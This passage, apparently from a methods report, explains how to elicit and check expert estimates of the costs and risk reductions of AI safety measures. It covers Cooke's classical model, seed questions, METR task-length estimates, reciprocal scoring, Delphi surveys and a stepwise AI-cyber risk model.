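The classical model averages probabilities. For every value *x*, the combined probability that the quantity is below *x* is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Many analysts average quantiles instead because it takes less work. They average the experts' 5% quantiles to get a combined 5% quantile, and do the same for the other quantiles.

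Suppose one engineer's 90% interval for a project is 10 to 20 weeks and another's is 50 to 60 weeks. Averaging their quantiles gives 30 to 40 weeks, a range both engineers think almost impossible. If both distributions are bell-shaped, averaging the probabilities gives about 11 to 59 weeks, which at least reflects the engineers' disagreement. Colson and Cooke report that averaged quantiles failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of the 33 studies.

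Even an analyst who needs only one number should ask experts for full probability distributions. In a study described by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200, whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance. A few extreme answers would also have little effect on the median of the experts' medians, but that method ignores how sure each expert was.

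Across 570 such predictions, averaging medians typically gave an error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted distribution and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted one. By these ratios, performance weights made the error only about 12% smaller than equal weights did. Most of the improvement came from combining whole distributions, which requires no seed questions. The 12% probably overstates the benefit of performance weights, since the comparison appears to use the same questions that set the weights.

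### Testing performance weights on new questions

A fair test of the weights would require the true answers to the target questions, which rarely become known. Researchers therefore set some seed questions aside, calculate weights from the rest, and compare the weighted and equally weighted combinations on the questions they set aside.

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Clemen tested whether the weights work on new questions by leaving out one seed at a time. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke used half of the seeds to predict the other half, and performance weights did better in 20 of 26 comparisons. Colson and Cooke then calculated weights from every possible subset containing 80% of the seeds, and performance weights did better in 26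 of 33 studies. When Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi expanded the collection, the figure rose to 42 of 49.

Colson and Cooke argue that testing performance weights by leaving out one seed question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives tails a 50% chance. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the expert who favours heads looks four times as credible, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out any result tilts the weights against it. Some of this bias probably remains when researchers leave out two questions in ten, but performance weights still did better in those tests.

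The tests score each method by calibration times information, the same product that sets the weights in Cooke's method. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this choice may have favoured Cooke's method. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better in the 49 studies, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights, where perfect calibration would average 0.5. Performance weights scored higher on the combined measure because their distributions were narrower.

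Cooke helped to run several of the tests that favoured performance weights, but not the most extensive one. Colson and Cooke report that Eggstaff and colleagues ran that test on 62 studies and found that performance weights did significantly better than equal weights. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those of the standard software.

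An analyst who is mainly worried about overconfidence should therefore start with equal weights. Performance weights are worth the extra work when good seed questions are available and the equally weighted distribution is too wide to help with the decision.

### What the critics say

Clemen also asked whether the method gives experts a reason to be honest on each question, and it doesn't always. An expert who knows the answers to all ten seeds and puts them inside her intervals can score at most 0.55 for calibration. If she deliberately misses two, one on each side, she can score 0.83. Cooke replies that the score rewards honesty about long-run frequencies, and that scoring each question separately has its own problems. He compares two forecasters who each give chances of rain for 1,000 days. For the first, it rains on 5% of the days when she says 5%, on 15% of the days when she says 15%,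 and so on. For the second, it never rains when he gives a chance below 50% and always rains when he gives a higher one. The second forecaster does better under the usual question-by-question scoring, though his stated probabilities are badly wrong. He would also be more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but a cost model uses the probabilities themselves, so Cooke's choice of score makes sense for that purpose.

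The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe think ten seed questions are too few to tell good experts from lucky ones. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020). *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replied that Bolger and Rowe had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. They answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle whether weighting experts is useful.

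Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later tested whether the differences between experts are due to luck alone. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each made-up expert had a random mix of real experts' answers. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did in 20. Some experts are therefore better than others at answering seed questions, though ten questions can't reliably rank two experts of similar ability.

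A newer criticism is that the answers to seed questions often share a cause. If a chip shortage delayed all ten of the engineer's projects, most of the true values could fall above her 95% quantiles. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated such cases and found that the usual test can reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should reject 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though this estimate depends on how Calleo modelled the links between seeds.

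The simplest correction replaces *n* with the effective number of independent questions. If the engineer's ten projects counted as only six independent ones, her score would rise from 0.10 to 0.29. Adding more projects from the same company in the same year would help less and less. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent questions.

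### Seed questions for AI safety costs

Suitable seed questions should be easier to find for AI safety costs than Bojke and colleagues expected them to be in health care, because companies have unpublished records of many of these costs. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi suggest looking for seeds among measurements that someone has made but not released.

| Possible seed question | Source of the true answer | Main weakness |
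|---|---|---|
| How much did a published classifier add to computing costs? | The developer's paper | Experts may remember the figure |
| What did last spring's outside testing cost? | Invoice | The company's own staff may have seen it |
| How many hours did a team spend on an unreleased evaluation? | Project log | Few teams log their hours |
| How many chip-hours will the classifier use next month? | Next month's bill | Covers computing but not labour |

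Hanea and Nane prefer questions about the future in the same subject as the target, so a question about next month's bill is the best type of seed. They consider past facts from the same subject reasonable and past facts from a neighbouring subject a last resort. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator wrote seed questions about past changes in food prices, then asked the same experts to forecast prices after Brexit. An analyst could similarly ask experts about the logged costs of old safety projects before asking about a new one.

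Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a day-long workshop with up to 35 target questions. They also advise asking one or two specialists to help write the seeds. Those specialists can't then join the panel, which is a real loss in a field as small as AI safety. A company's staff have an unfair advantage on seeds from its own records, so the analyst should draw seeds from several companies or score insiders and outsiders separately.

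The classical model assumes that skill on the seed questions carries over to the target questions, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment by Cooke and a colleague in which teachers at a technical college scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, which suggests that the scores reflect real expertise. But Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which people who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. They conclude that seed and target questions should have exactly the same format.

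An expert who estimates project hours well will probably do so for a similar project, but may not be good at estimating the effect of a safety measure. Seed questions about hours would probably have given high weights to the developers in METR's 2025 trial, who seem to have reported their working time accurately but were wrong about whether AI saved them time.

Even one known answer can help check memory. If a team logged its hours on only one of six projects, the analyst can ask the team to recall its hours on all six, then compare the recalled figure for the logged project with the log. One project is too few to set weights for combining experts' estimates, but a team that recalls 200 hours when the log has 500 has probably underestimated the other five projects too.

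### Forecasts of energy costs

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the 2019 energy technology costs implied by earlier forecasts with the actual costs. They had both expert estimates and observed costs for six technologies. They compared the experts' forecasts with those of models that project past costs forward. Some of these models use Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total installed capacity doubles, and others use Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year.

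The models' ranges contained the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to those costs. Both underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this mainly to new policies and to social and market forces that transformed the energy sector. Although the experts had been less accurate about 2019, they generally gave narrower ranges than the models for costs in 2030. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that other reviews of past forecasts have also found experts seriously overconfident.

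Energy experts were predicting costs years ahead, which is harder than estimating what a finished project cost. But a legislature considering a rule for AI companies needs to know future costs, and these can change quickly. The computing overhead of Anthropic's classifiers, for example, fell from 23.7% to about 1%. An expert who had extrapolated cautiously from the older figure would have greatly overestimated the new one. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* makes the same point about climate policy, where decisions based on such forecasts may overstate the cost of cutting emissions. If an analyst has several years of cost data, it's worth fitting a trend and showing it to the panel. Most AI safety measures have only one or two data points, so there is no trend model to compare with the experts' estimates.

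### How well experts estimate task lengths

METR's work is a closer comparison, because its tasks are software jobs much like those in a safety project. To measure how long a task AI systems can complete, METR needs to know how long each task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR usually hires skilled professionals to attempt a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. When METR has no reliable measurement, it often uses an expert's estimate. These estimates matter most for long tasks, which are expensive to measure. In January 2026, METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

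In March, METR (2026) checked the estimates on tasks that also had measured times. The estimates were made before the measurements, so the measurements could not have influenced them. About 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length, which METR inferred from the measured times. A single person's measured time was not much more accurate, with 80% within a factor of about 3.

METR describes these errors with log-normal distributions whose standard deviations are 1.05 for estimates and 0.78 for single attempts. For a task that an expert puts at eight hours, this gives a 90% interval of

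8 ÷ e^(1.645 × 1.05) to 8 × e^(1.645 × 1.05), or about 1.4 to 45 hours.

An analyst who has only one expert's estimate for a safety task should use a range about this wide, unless evidence shows that the expert is better than METR's estimators. A single timed attempt still gives an interval of 2.2 to 29 hours. Since (1.05 ÷ 0.78)² is about 1.8, one timed attempt is about as informative as two independent estimates. Timing someone for a whole day may therefore not be worthwhile if two or three experts can each give an estimate in a few minutes, although experts who have read the same task description will share some errors.

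The measured times aren't a perfect standard either. METR's contractors knew less about each project than someone who works on it every day, so they probably took longer. But METR leaves out failed attempts, and METR (2026) acknowledges that counting them as evidence of a longer task would raise the measured lengths. METR thinks different conventions about human times could change its results by a factor of more than 1.25.

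Random errors also tend to make the highest estimates too high. The tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately ones that someone overestimated, so METR thinks most of its longest tasks are probably shorter than listed. Correcting for this might cut about 30% from its figures for the longest tasks that leading models complete half the time, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. The same bias arises when an analyst ranks a company's safety projects by estimated cost, so the few with the highest estimates are the ones to check against invoices and logs first.

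## Checking answers when the true value is unknown

An analyst can score experts with seed questions only if known answers exist for similar quantities. Many AI safety measures have no such answers, and no invoices or logs either. The analyst can still check whether the experts' answers agree with each other and with outside facts.

| Check | Statistic | What failure suggests | What a pass can't rule out |
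|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same person again later | Intraclass correlation, ratio of answers | Guessing, or an unclear question | A bias the person has both times |
| Ask for the same quantity in two forms | Ratio, overlap of intervals | The form of the question drives the answer | A bias that affects both forms |
| Ask several people about one project | Ratio, overlap of intervals | Someone is wrong, or they counted different things | Something they all forgot |
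| Add up the parts | Total ÷ sum of parts | Forgotten or double-counted work | The same omission in both |
| Compare with a rough outside calculation | Ratio | An error in one of them, or different definitions | Errors smaller than the calculation's own |

### Asking again later

Psychologists call the first check test–retest reliability. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen applied it to seven experienced software developers, who estimated how long 60 programming tasks would take. The developers worked in three sessions, about a month apart, and estimated six of the tasks twice. The higher estimate for a repeated task was on average 71% above the lower one, and the median gap was 50%. Every developer had at least one repeated task for which the higher estimate was at least double the lower.

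The developer with the smallest average gap gave these estimates, in hours:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 7.5 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Second estimate | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 28 |
| Higher ÷ lower | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

The *intraclass correlation* condenses such a table into one number. It is 1 if the two answers always match, and around 0 if two answers to the same question are no closer than answers to different questions. With two answers per question, a simple version is

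(*B* − *W*) ÷ (*B* + *W*),

where *B* is twice the variance of the pairs' averages and *W* is half the average squared difference within a pair. For this developer *B* is 9.28 and *W* is 1.38, which gives 0.74.

*Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* would class 0.74 as moderate, while *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of how consistently doctors score scans of heel fractures, would class it as good. The scan study also required the scores themselves to agree, whereas an ordinary correlation only measures whether they rise and fall together. If the developer's later estimates had all been exactly double the earlier ones, the ordinary correlation would be 1, but the intraclass correlation would be only 0.35.

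The developer's totals, 30 and 28 hours, are much closer together than most of the individual estimates because the errors partly cancelled. Across all seven developers, adding up the six tasks reduced the median gap from 50% to 36%. An analyst who needs only a project's total cost should therefore test the total.

When someone gives two different estimates for the same task, the difference limits how accurate the estimates can be. Grimstad and Jørgensen calculate that even if the true time always lay midway between a developer's two estimates, each estimate would be wrong by about 20% on average. Consistency is only weak evidence of accuracy because, as they point out, someone who answers "10 hours" to every question is perfectly consistent.

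People may also repeat an answer they remember giving. Hiding six repeated tasks among 60 made this unlikely, but an engineer will remember being asked how long her only classifier took. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) recommends parallel versions of a test when taking it once would affect the result the second time. For the classifier, the analyst could ask how many hours she spent on it in the first interview, and what share of each month in the second.

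### Asking in two forms

In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016) asked cancer specialists in two ways what share of patients with a rare spinal complication of prostate cancer treatment would become paralysed. In one, the specialists placed 20 crosses on a chart, as in chips and bins. In the other, they gave the lowest, highest and most likely values, then a probability for each of four intervals between them.

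Six of the 27 specialists invited completed both forms. Their combined distributions had a mean of 10% with the crosses and 14% with the intervals. Weighting the specialists by their answers to a single seed question changed these means to 9% and 19%. The form may matter more than these differences suggest, because the specialists answered both versions in one interview, which lasted 28 minutes on average, and could remember their earlier answer.

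The disagreement didn't affect the decision. The new drug cost between £162,600 and £175,500 per extra year of life in full health, depending on the form and the weights, which is well above the British health service's usual limit of £20,000 to £30,000. An analyst should therefore run the cost model with both answers before spending more of the experts' time reconciling them.

AI safety researchers did much worse on a harder question. In an experiment, six of them used two methods to estimate the relative value of the nine grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. They were to judge each grant by its results, compared with what would have happened without it. In the first method, they compared pairs of grants in an app, giving answers such as "A is 2 to 10 times as valuable as B", and software converted the comparisons to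 a single scale. In the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant from the same category, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Five of the six completed both methods.

In many cases, one person's two 90% intervals for the same grant did not overlap. This is strong evidence of overconfidence. If two bell-shaped estimates are well calibrated, equally wide and independent, their 90% intervals fail to overlap only about 2% of the time. One person's two estimates probably share some errors, which should make this even rarer.

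The design caused some of the failure. The organiser had not made clear whether to estimate a grant's actual value or its expected value, which is the average over everything that might have happened. Some researchers also thought certain grants had done harm, but the organiser's averaging method couldn't handle negative values.

The researchers also disagreed. Before any discussion, one attributed 71% of the nine grants' total value to a single grant, for research on AI governance at the University of Oxford. After an hour's discussion, all six gave 90% intervals for that grant, on a scale where all the grants together were worth about 100. The narrowest ran from 48 to 90, the widest from 0.1 to 1,000, and another from −16 to 54. All six overlap, but only between 48 and 54, and the widest was almost certain to overlap with the others. The agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, because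 the researchers had received the same briefing, which included some of the organiser's opinions, and most of them had just heard each other's arguments. Estimates from a separate group that had seen neither the briefing nor the arguments would be a better test.

One reader objected that the distributions added complexity for little benefit, and that it was unclear what they represented. A researcher who thinks a project has an 80% chance of being useless and a 20% chance of being worth 10 units could report a narrow range around the expected value of 2, or a wide range with most of its probability at zero. Both are reasonable, but an analyst can't meaningfully compare one researcher's narrow range with another's wide one. The organiser replied that distributions reveal disagreements and help show where more research would be worthwhile. The reader is probably right that single numbers are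 enough for ranking grants by expected value, but the intervals were needed to find out how overconfident the researchers were.

### Comparing people, and adding up the parts

Suppose a team lead remembers that a classifier took 24 person-weeks, with a 90% interval of 18 to 30, and an engineer remembers 40, with an interval of 32 to 50. The intervals don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong if both people are describing the same work, but often they have different work in mind. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite a study in which 14 project leaders estimated the effort for one software project. The estimates averaged 28 person-months with a standard deviation of 18, but the leaders may have imagined building different software. The analyst should ask both people what they included before deciding that someone's memory is bad.

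The adding-up check compares a person's figure for the whole project with the sum of her figures for its parts. If an engineer says the project took 500 hours but her figures for the activities add up to 700, her total is 0.71 times the sum. She may have counted meetings under several activities, or forgotten some of the work when she gave the total.

The median of a total doesn't have to equal the sum of the medians of its parts. Suppose a project has four independent activities, and the hours each takes follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 100 and a 90% interval of 44 to 228. The medians add up to 400 hours, but the median of the total is about 440, because each activity can overrun by more than it can underrun. The analyst should compare means instead, because the mean of the total always equals the sum of the activities' means.

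The separate effects of several measures often don't add up to their combined effect, because the measures overlap. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked skilled forecasters how many American deaths from COVID-19 various policies would prevent in 2020. The forecasters estimated that a mask mandate, free masks and a stay-at-home order would together prevent a little over 40,000 deaths. This was less than the sum of their three separate estimates, since someone who stays at home gains little from a mask. Similarly, two classifiers that each stop half of all attacks may together stop far fewer than three-quarters if they catch the same ones.

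### Consistent answers that share a bias

Suppose three engineers spent 500 hours on a classifier, including 200 on an abandoned version they have since forgotten. Asked separately for the total, they say 290, 300 and 310 hours. A month later they say 300, 300 and 310. One of them lists 100 hours of writing rules, 120 of training and 80 of testing, which adds up to 300. Their answers pass the first four checks in the table, but all are about 40% too low. A computing bill that shows two separate rounds of training would reveal the mistake.

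Before starting the tasks in METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, developers estimated how much time AI would save them. After weeks of experience, they gave nearly the same estimate, although AI had slowed them down.

Discussion can correct an omission if at least one person notices it. In another experiment, 20 software professionals estimated the effort for a project, first alone and then in five groups of four. The groups' estimates were less optimistic than the individual ones and closer to the actual effort, possibly because the groups thought of more activities. The analyst should still collect private answers before the discussion.

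### Trade-off questions and outside figures

Some surveys ask people to trade one good against another because neither is easy to price. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* describes a blogger's survey of readers with experience in AI safety. It asked them to value various goods in units of one extra technical researcher trained by an AI safety research programme such as MATS. The blogger excluded 11 of the 61 respondents, mostly for failing a comprehension question. The median answers implied that one extra researcher was as valuable as $125,000 for a good grantmaker to spend.

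Readers then worked out what else the medians implied. Improving American AI policy by five percentage points was worth about 65 researchers, and therefore $8.1 million for a grantmaker, 13 AI academics or 32.5 people who make good explanatory videos. One reader called these rates "extremely implausibly bearish on public policy". Another replied that think tanks asking for $2 million to $5 million seemed influential, so $8.1 million might well buy that much improvement.

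The exchange rates are bound to be consistent with one another because the survey valued every good in the same unit. If an academic is worth five researchers and a video-maker is worth two, the academic must be worth 2.5 video-makers. Testing consistency would have required asking some people directly how many video-makers equal one academic. An answer of 10 instead of 2.5 would have shown that the values depend on how the question is asked.

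The wording was also a problem. The survey defined a five-point improvement as moving the middle of the range of possible policies from the 50th to the 55th percentile, judged by each respondent's own idea of a good outcome. One reader expected almost any clarification to change people's answers wildly.

The price of a researcher is easier to check against an outside figure. A reader who appeared to work at MATS said that $100,000, the blogger's rounded value, was four to five times what it costs to add one person to the programme. That implies a cost of $20,000 to $25,000. The median answer was at least five times that cost, but respondents were estimating the value of a typical graduate, who may be better than the last person admitted. Other people also pay for much of a researcher's earlier training. The gap could mean that MATS is a bargain, that respondents overvalued researchers, or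 that the two figures measure different things.

Outside calculations can be wrong too. To estimate how much the Oxford group reduces existential risk, the organiser of the grants experiment multiplied a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would be built in Britain, a 90% chance that Google DeepMind would build it, and a rise of five percentage points in the chance that it goes well. The product is 0.16%, but the published answer was half that, 0.081%. A second version that used ranges for the inputs gave 0.52%. Because the results vary by a factor of six, such a calculation might reveal that an estimate is a hundred times the true value, but not that it is double the true value.

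### Rewarding agreement with another group

The checks so far happen after people have answered. Reciprocal scoring gives experts a reason to answer carefully even when nobody will ever learn the truth. It pays them for matching another group's median. Karger and colleagues use two teams of skilled forecasters who can't communicate. If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and be right on average, her best strategy is to work hard and report what she believes.

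Reciprocal scoring can also reward a lazy consensus. In the paper's example, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three expect any one of these answers, none of them gains by giving a different one. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the modelling, 500 million is the only answer that none of them would gain by changing. Reciprocal scoring therefore needs people with a reputation for careful work.

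In their test with 1,284 people, Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. They randomly assigned people to three groups. In two of them, the five best forecasters won $100 each, either for matching the actual outcomes or for matching 17 superforecasters. In the third group, the prizes went to people at random. Lower scores mean smaller errors:

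| Group | Median score for best guesses | Median score for full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Matching superforecasters worked about as well as matching the truth when participants gave best guesses, and slightly less well when they gave full ranges. Lehmann cautions that skilled forecasters might respond differently from these participants and might be better at colluding.

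In a second study, two teams, each of about a dozen skilled forecasters, predicted each other's answers. In August 2020 they estimated how many Americans would die from COVID-19 that year and the next, and how 13 policies or policy packages would change those numbers. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can observe the policies' effects, but the forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were much too low. The pooled median forecast was 280,000 for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when almost 317,000 had died by late September. The policy rankings might still be right, but the teams' agreement doesn't show that they are.

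The payment can even push people towards a shared error. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight *α* and about the prize with weight *π*. Her best answer is

(*α* × her own belief + *π* × the answer she expects from others) ÷ (*α* + *π*).

Suppose a red-teamer believes that a classifier stops 40% of serious attackers but expects the other team to say 70%. If she cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will answer (40 + 3 × 70) ÷ 4 = 62.5%. In the second study, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards admitted sometimes reporting something other than their true belief, though the average difference was only about 15%.

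Large teams reduce this problem, because someone on the other side has probably found the same information. If each person has a 10% chance of finding it, a team of 50 misses it 0.5% of the time. A team of four, which is more realistic for a panel of AI safety specialists, misses it 66% of the time.

A good record doesn't protect forecasters from shared errors about AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, checks predictions that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what later happened, and the experts gave 24.6%. Paying the experts to match the superforecasters would have made their forecasts worse. Short-term accuracy also barely correlated with people's views on long-term risks, so an analyst can't use it to decide which group to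 trust about those risks.

### What to do when a check fails

If a second interview doesn't explain the inconsistency, the analyst can widen the interval. With several pairs of repeated answers, the typical error of one answer on a logarithmic scale is

*σ* = √(average of (log ratio)² ÷ 2),

and the 90% interval runs from the answer divided by e^(1.645*σ*) to the answer multiplied by it. The 42 pairs that Grimstad and Jørgensen collected give a *σ* of 0.42, so an estimate of 10 hours should have a range of at least 5 to 20. Averaging a person's two answers reduces *σ* to 0.30, which gives a range of about 6 to 16 hours around an average of 10. Both ranges allow only for inconsistency. They need to be wider still to cover biases that affect both answers.

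It is better to drop a question if people can't agree on what it means. For example, if they interpret "a five-point improvement in policy" differently, their answers describe different quantities, and a wider interval won't help. The analyst can instead ask a more concrete question, or calculate how large the unknown quantity would have to be to change the decision.

If people disagree for a reason they can explain, the analyst should report their answers separately. Suppose the team lead's estimate of 24 person-weeks for the classifier excludes data collection, and the engineer's estimate of 40 includes it. The average, 32, would describe neither version of the project. A company that already has the data should use 24, and one that has to collect it should use 40.

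## Eliciting how much safety measures reduce harm

No document records how much harm a misuse classifier prevented, even when an invoice shows what it cost, so analysts elicit estimates from experts in two ways. Some ask experts directly how effective a measure is. Others break the path to harm into steps, ask experts about each step, and multiply the answers in a model. Asking directly is quick and lets experts use everything they know, but readers can't see how the experts reached their answers. A model lets readers see the reasoning but omits whatever the modeller didn't think of.

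### Asking about the whole effect

In 2024, researchers surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures against large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. Later studies have used the Delphi method instead of a single survey. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study from January and February 2025, in which 24 American specialists assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The specialists doubted that most of these would do much to prevent a catastrophe, and they became more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds. They thought the most promising measures were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They thought the least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors.

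The specialists considered whether each measure was desirable and feasible as well as effective, so this ranking doesn't show that voluntary standards work better than audits. They thought Congress was unlikely to pass comprehensive rules within five to ten years. Suppose that audits would cut the risk by 40% but have a 5% chance of becoming law, while voluntary standards would cut it by 5% and have a 60% chance of adoption. The expected reductions are 2% and 3%, so a campaigner might prefer the voluntary standards, but a legislature that already has the votes for audits should choose audits. An analyst should therefore ask separately how effective a measure would be if adopted and how likely it is to be adopted.

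In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts for probabilities, which are more useful than ratings in a cost-effectiveness model. They ran a three-round Delphi study in late 2025 with 272 experts from around the world, covering 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided probability among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional AI-specific measures, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

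| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Saeri and colleagues note that risks with a higher starting probability have more room to fall, so a large drop may not mean that a risk is easy to reduce. Comparing relative reductions partly corrects for this. The experts expected the largest relative reduction for competitive dynamics, the risk that companies or countries racing each other will release unsafe systems.

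In the study, mitigations lowered the average severity of each risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the 1-to-5 scale, but equal falls in the average can represent very different amounts of harm. Moving 10% of the probability from level 2 to level 1 lowers the average by 0.1, and so does moving 10% from level 5 to level 4. The first change prevents very little harm, while the second could prevent 100,000 expected deaths, since level 5 starts at a million deaths and level 4 can mean far fewer. An analyst can use such ratings to see which risks a panel considers worse, but can't divide a budget by a fall of 0.44 points to get a cost per unit of harm prevented.

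For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes uncertainty about the panel's average probability, not about the risk itself. With four times as many experts and the same spread of opinions, the interval would be about half as wide, even if the experts knew no more about AI. An analyst who wants a range for a cost-effectiveness model should therefore use the spread of the experts' individual answers.

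The experts may also have had different catastrophes in mind. They had to combine ten kinds of harm listed in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, including physical harm, financial loss and damage to democratic norms. The scale treats more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in losses as equally catastrophic, which values a death at $100,000. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* equates 10,000 deaths with $120 billion, or $12 million per death. At that rate, $100 billion corresponds to about 8,300 deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent.

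Losses of $100 billion are not extreme for cybercrime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised that cost by 4% for five years, the extra losses would reach $100 billion. An expert who counts gradual losses should therefore give a much higher probability of losses that large than one who imagines a single devastating attack.

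The mitigation scenario is vaguer still. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept it short because a specific figure, such as a share of national income, might have anchored the answers. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies as a result. One may have pictured voluntary testing and another strict licensing. The study is evidence that experts think the risks can be reduced, but an analyst can't estimate the cost of achieving the nine-point fall without knowing which policies would produce it.

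### Splitting the harm into steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a stepwise method developed at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They borrowed much of it from nuclear safety and other high-risk industries. The basic formula is

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

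*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated AI's effect on one of them, a ransomware attack on a small company. In this scenario, moderately skilled attackers break in through software exposed to the internet, steal the company's data, lock its computers and demand money.

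The modellers split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. They divided the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, such as gaining entry or moving from one machine to another. An attack succeeds only if every step does. The modellers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using sources such as police reports and security companies' data. A cybersecurity expert then reviewed the values.

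They then linked these factors to AI systems' performance on two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). They selected five tasks from each and ranked them by difficulty. The experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given one. When a company releases a new model, an analyst can look up its benchmark scores instead of reconvening the panel. However, neither benchmark tests skills such as deceiving an employee, so the experts had to guess how well a hacking score predicts those skills.

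The modellers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert supplied 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors with five tasks for each. Each estimate took four numbers because the questions had the four-step form, so every expert gave 200 numbers per round, along with written reasons. The experts completed two rounds, following the IDEA procedure. Estimating this one scenario took about eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers used language models in place of experts.

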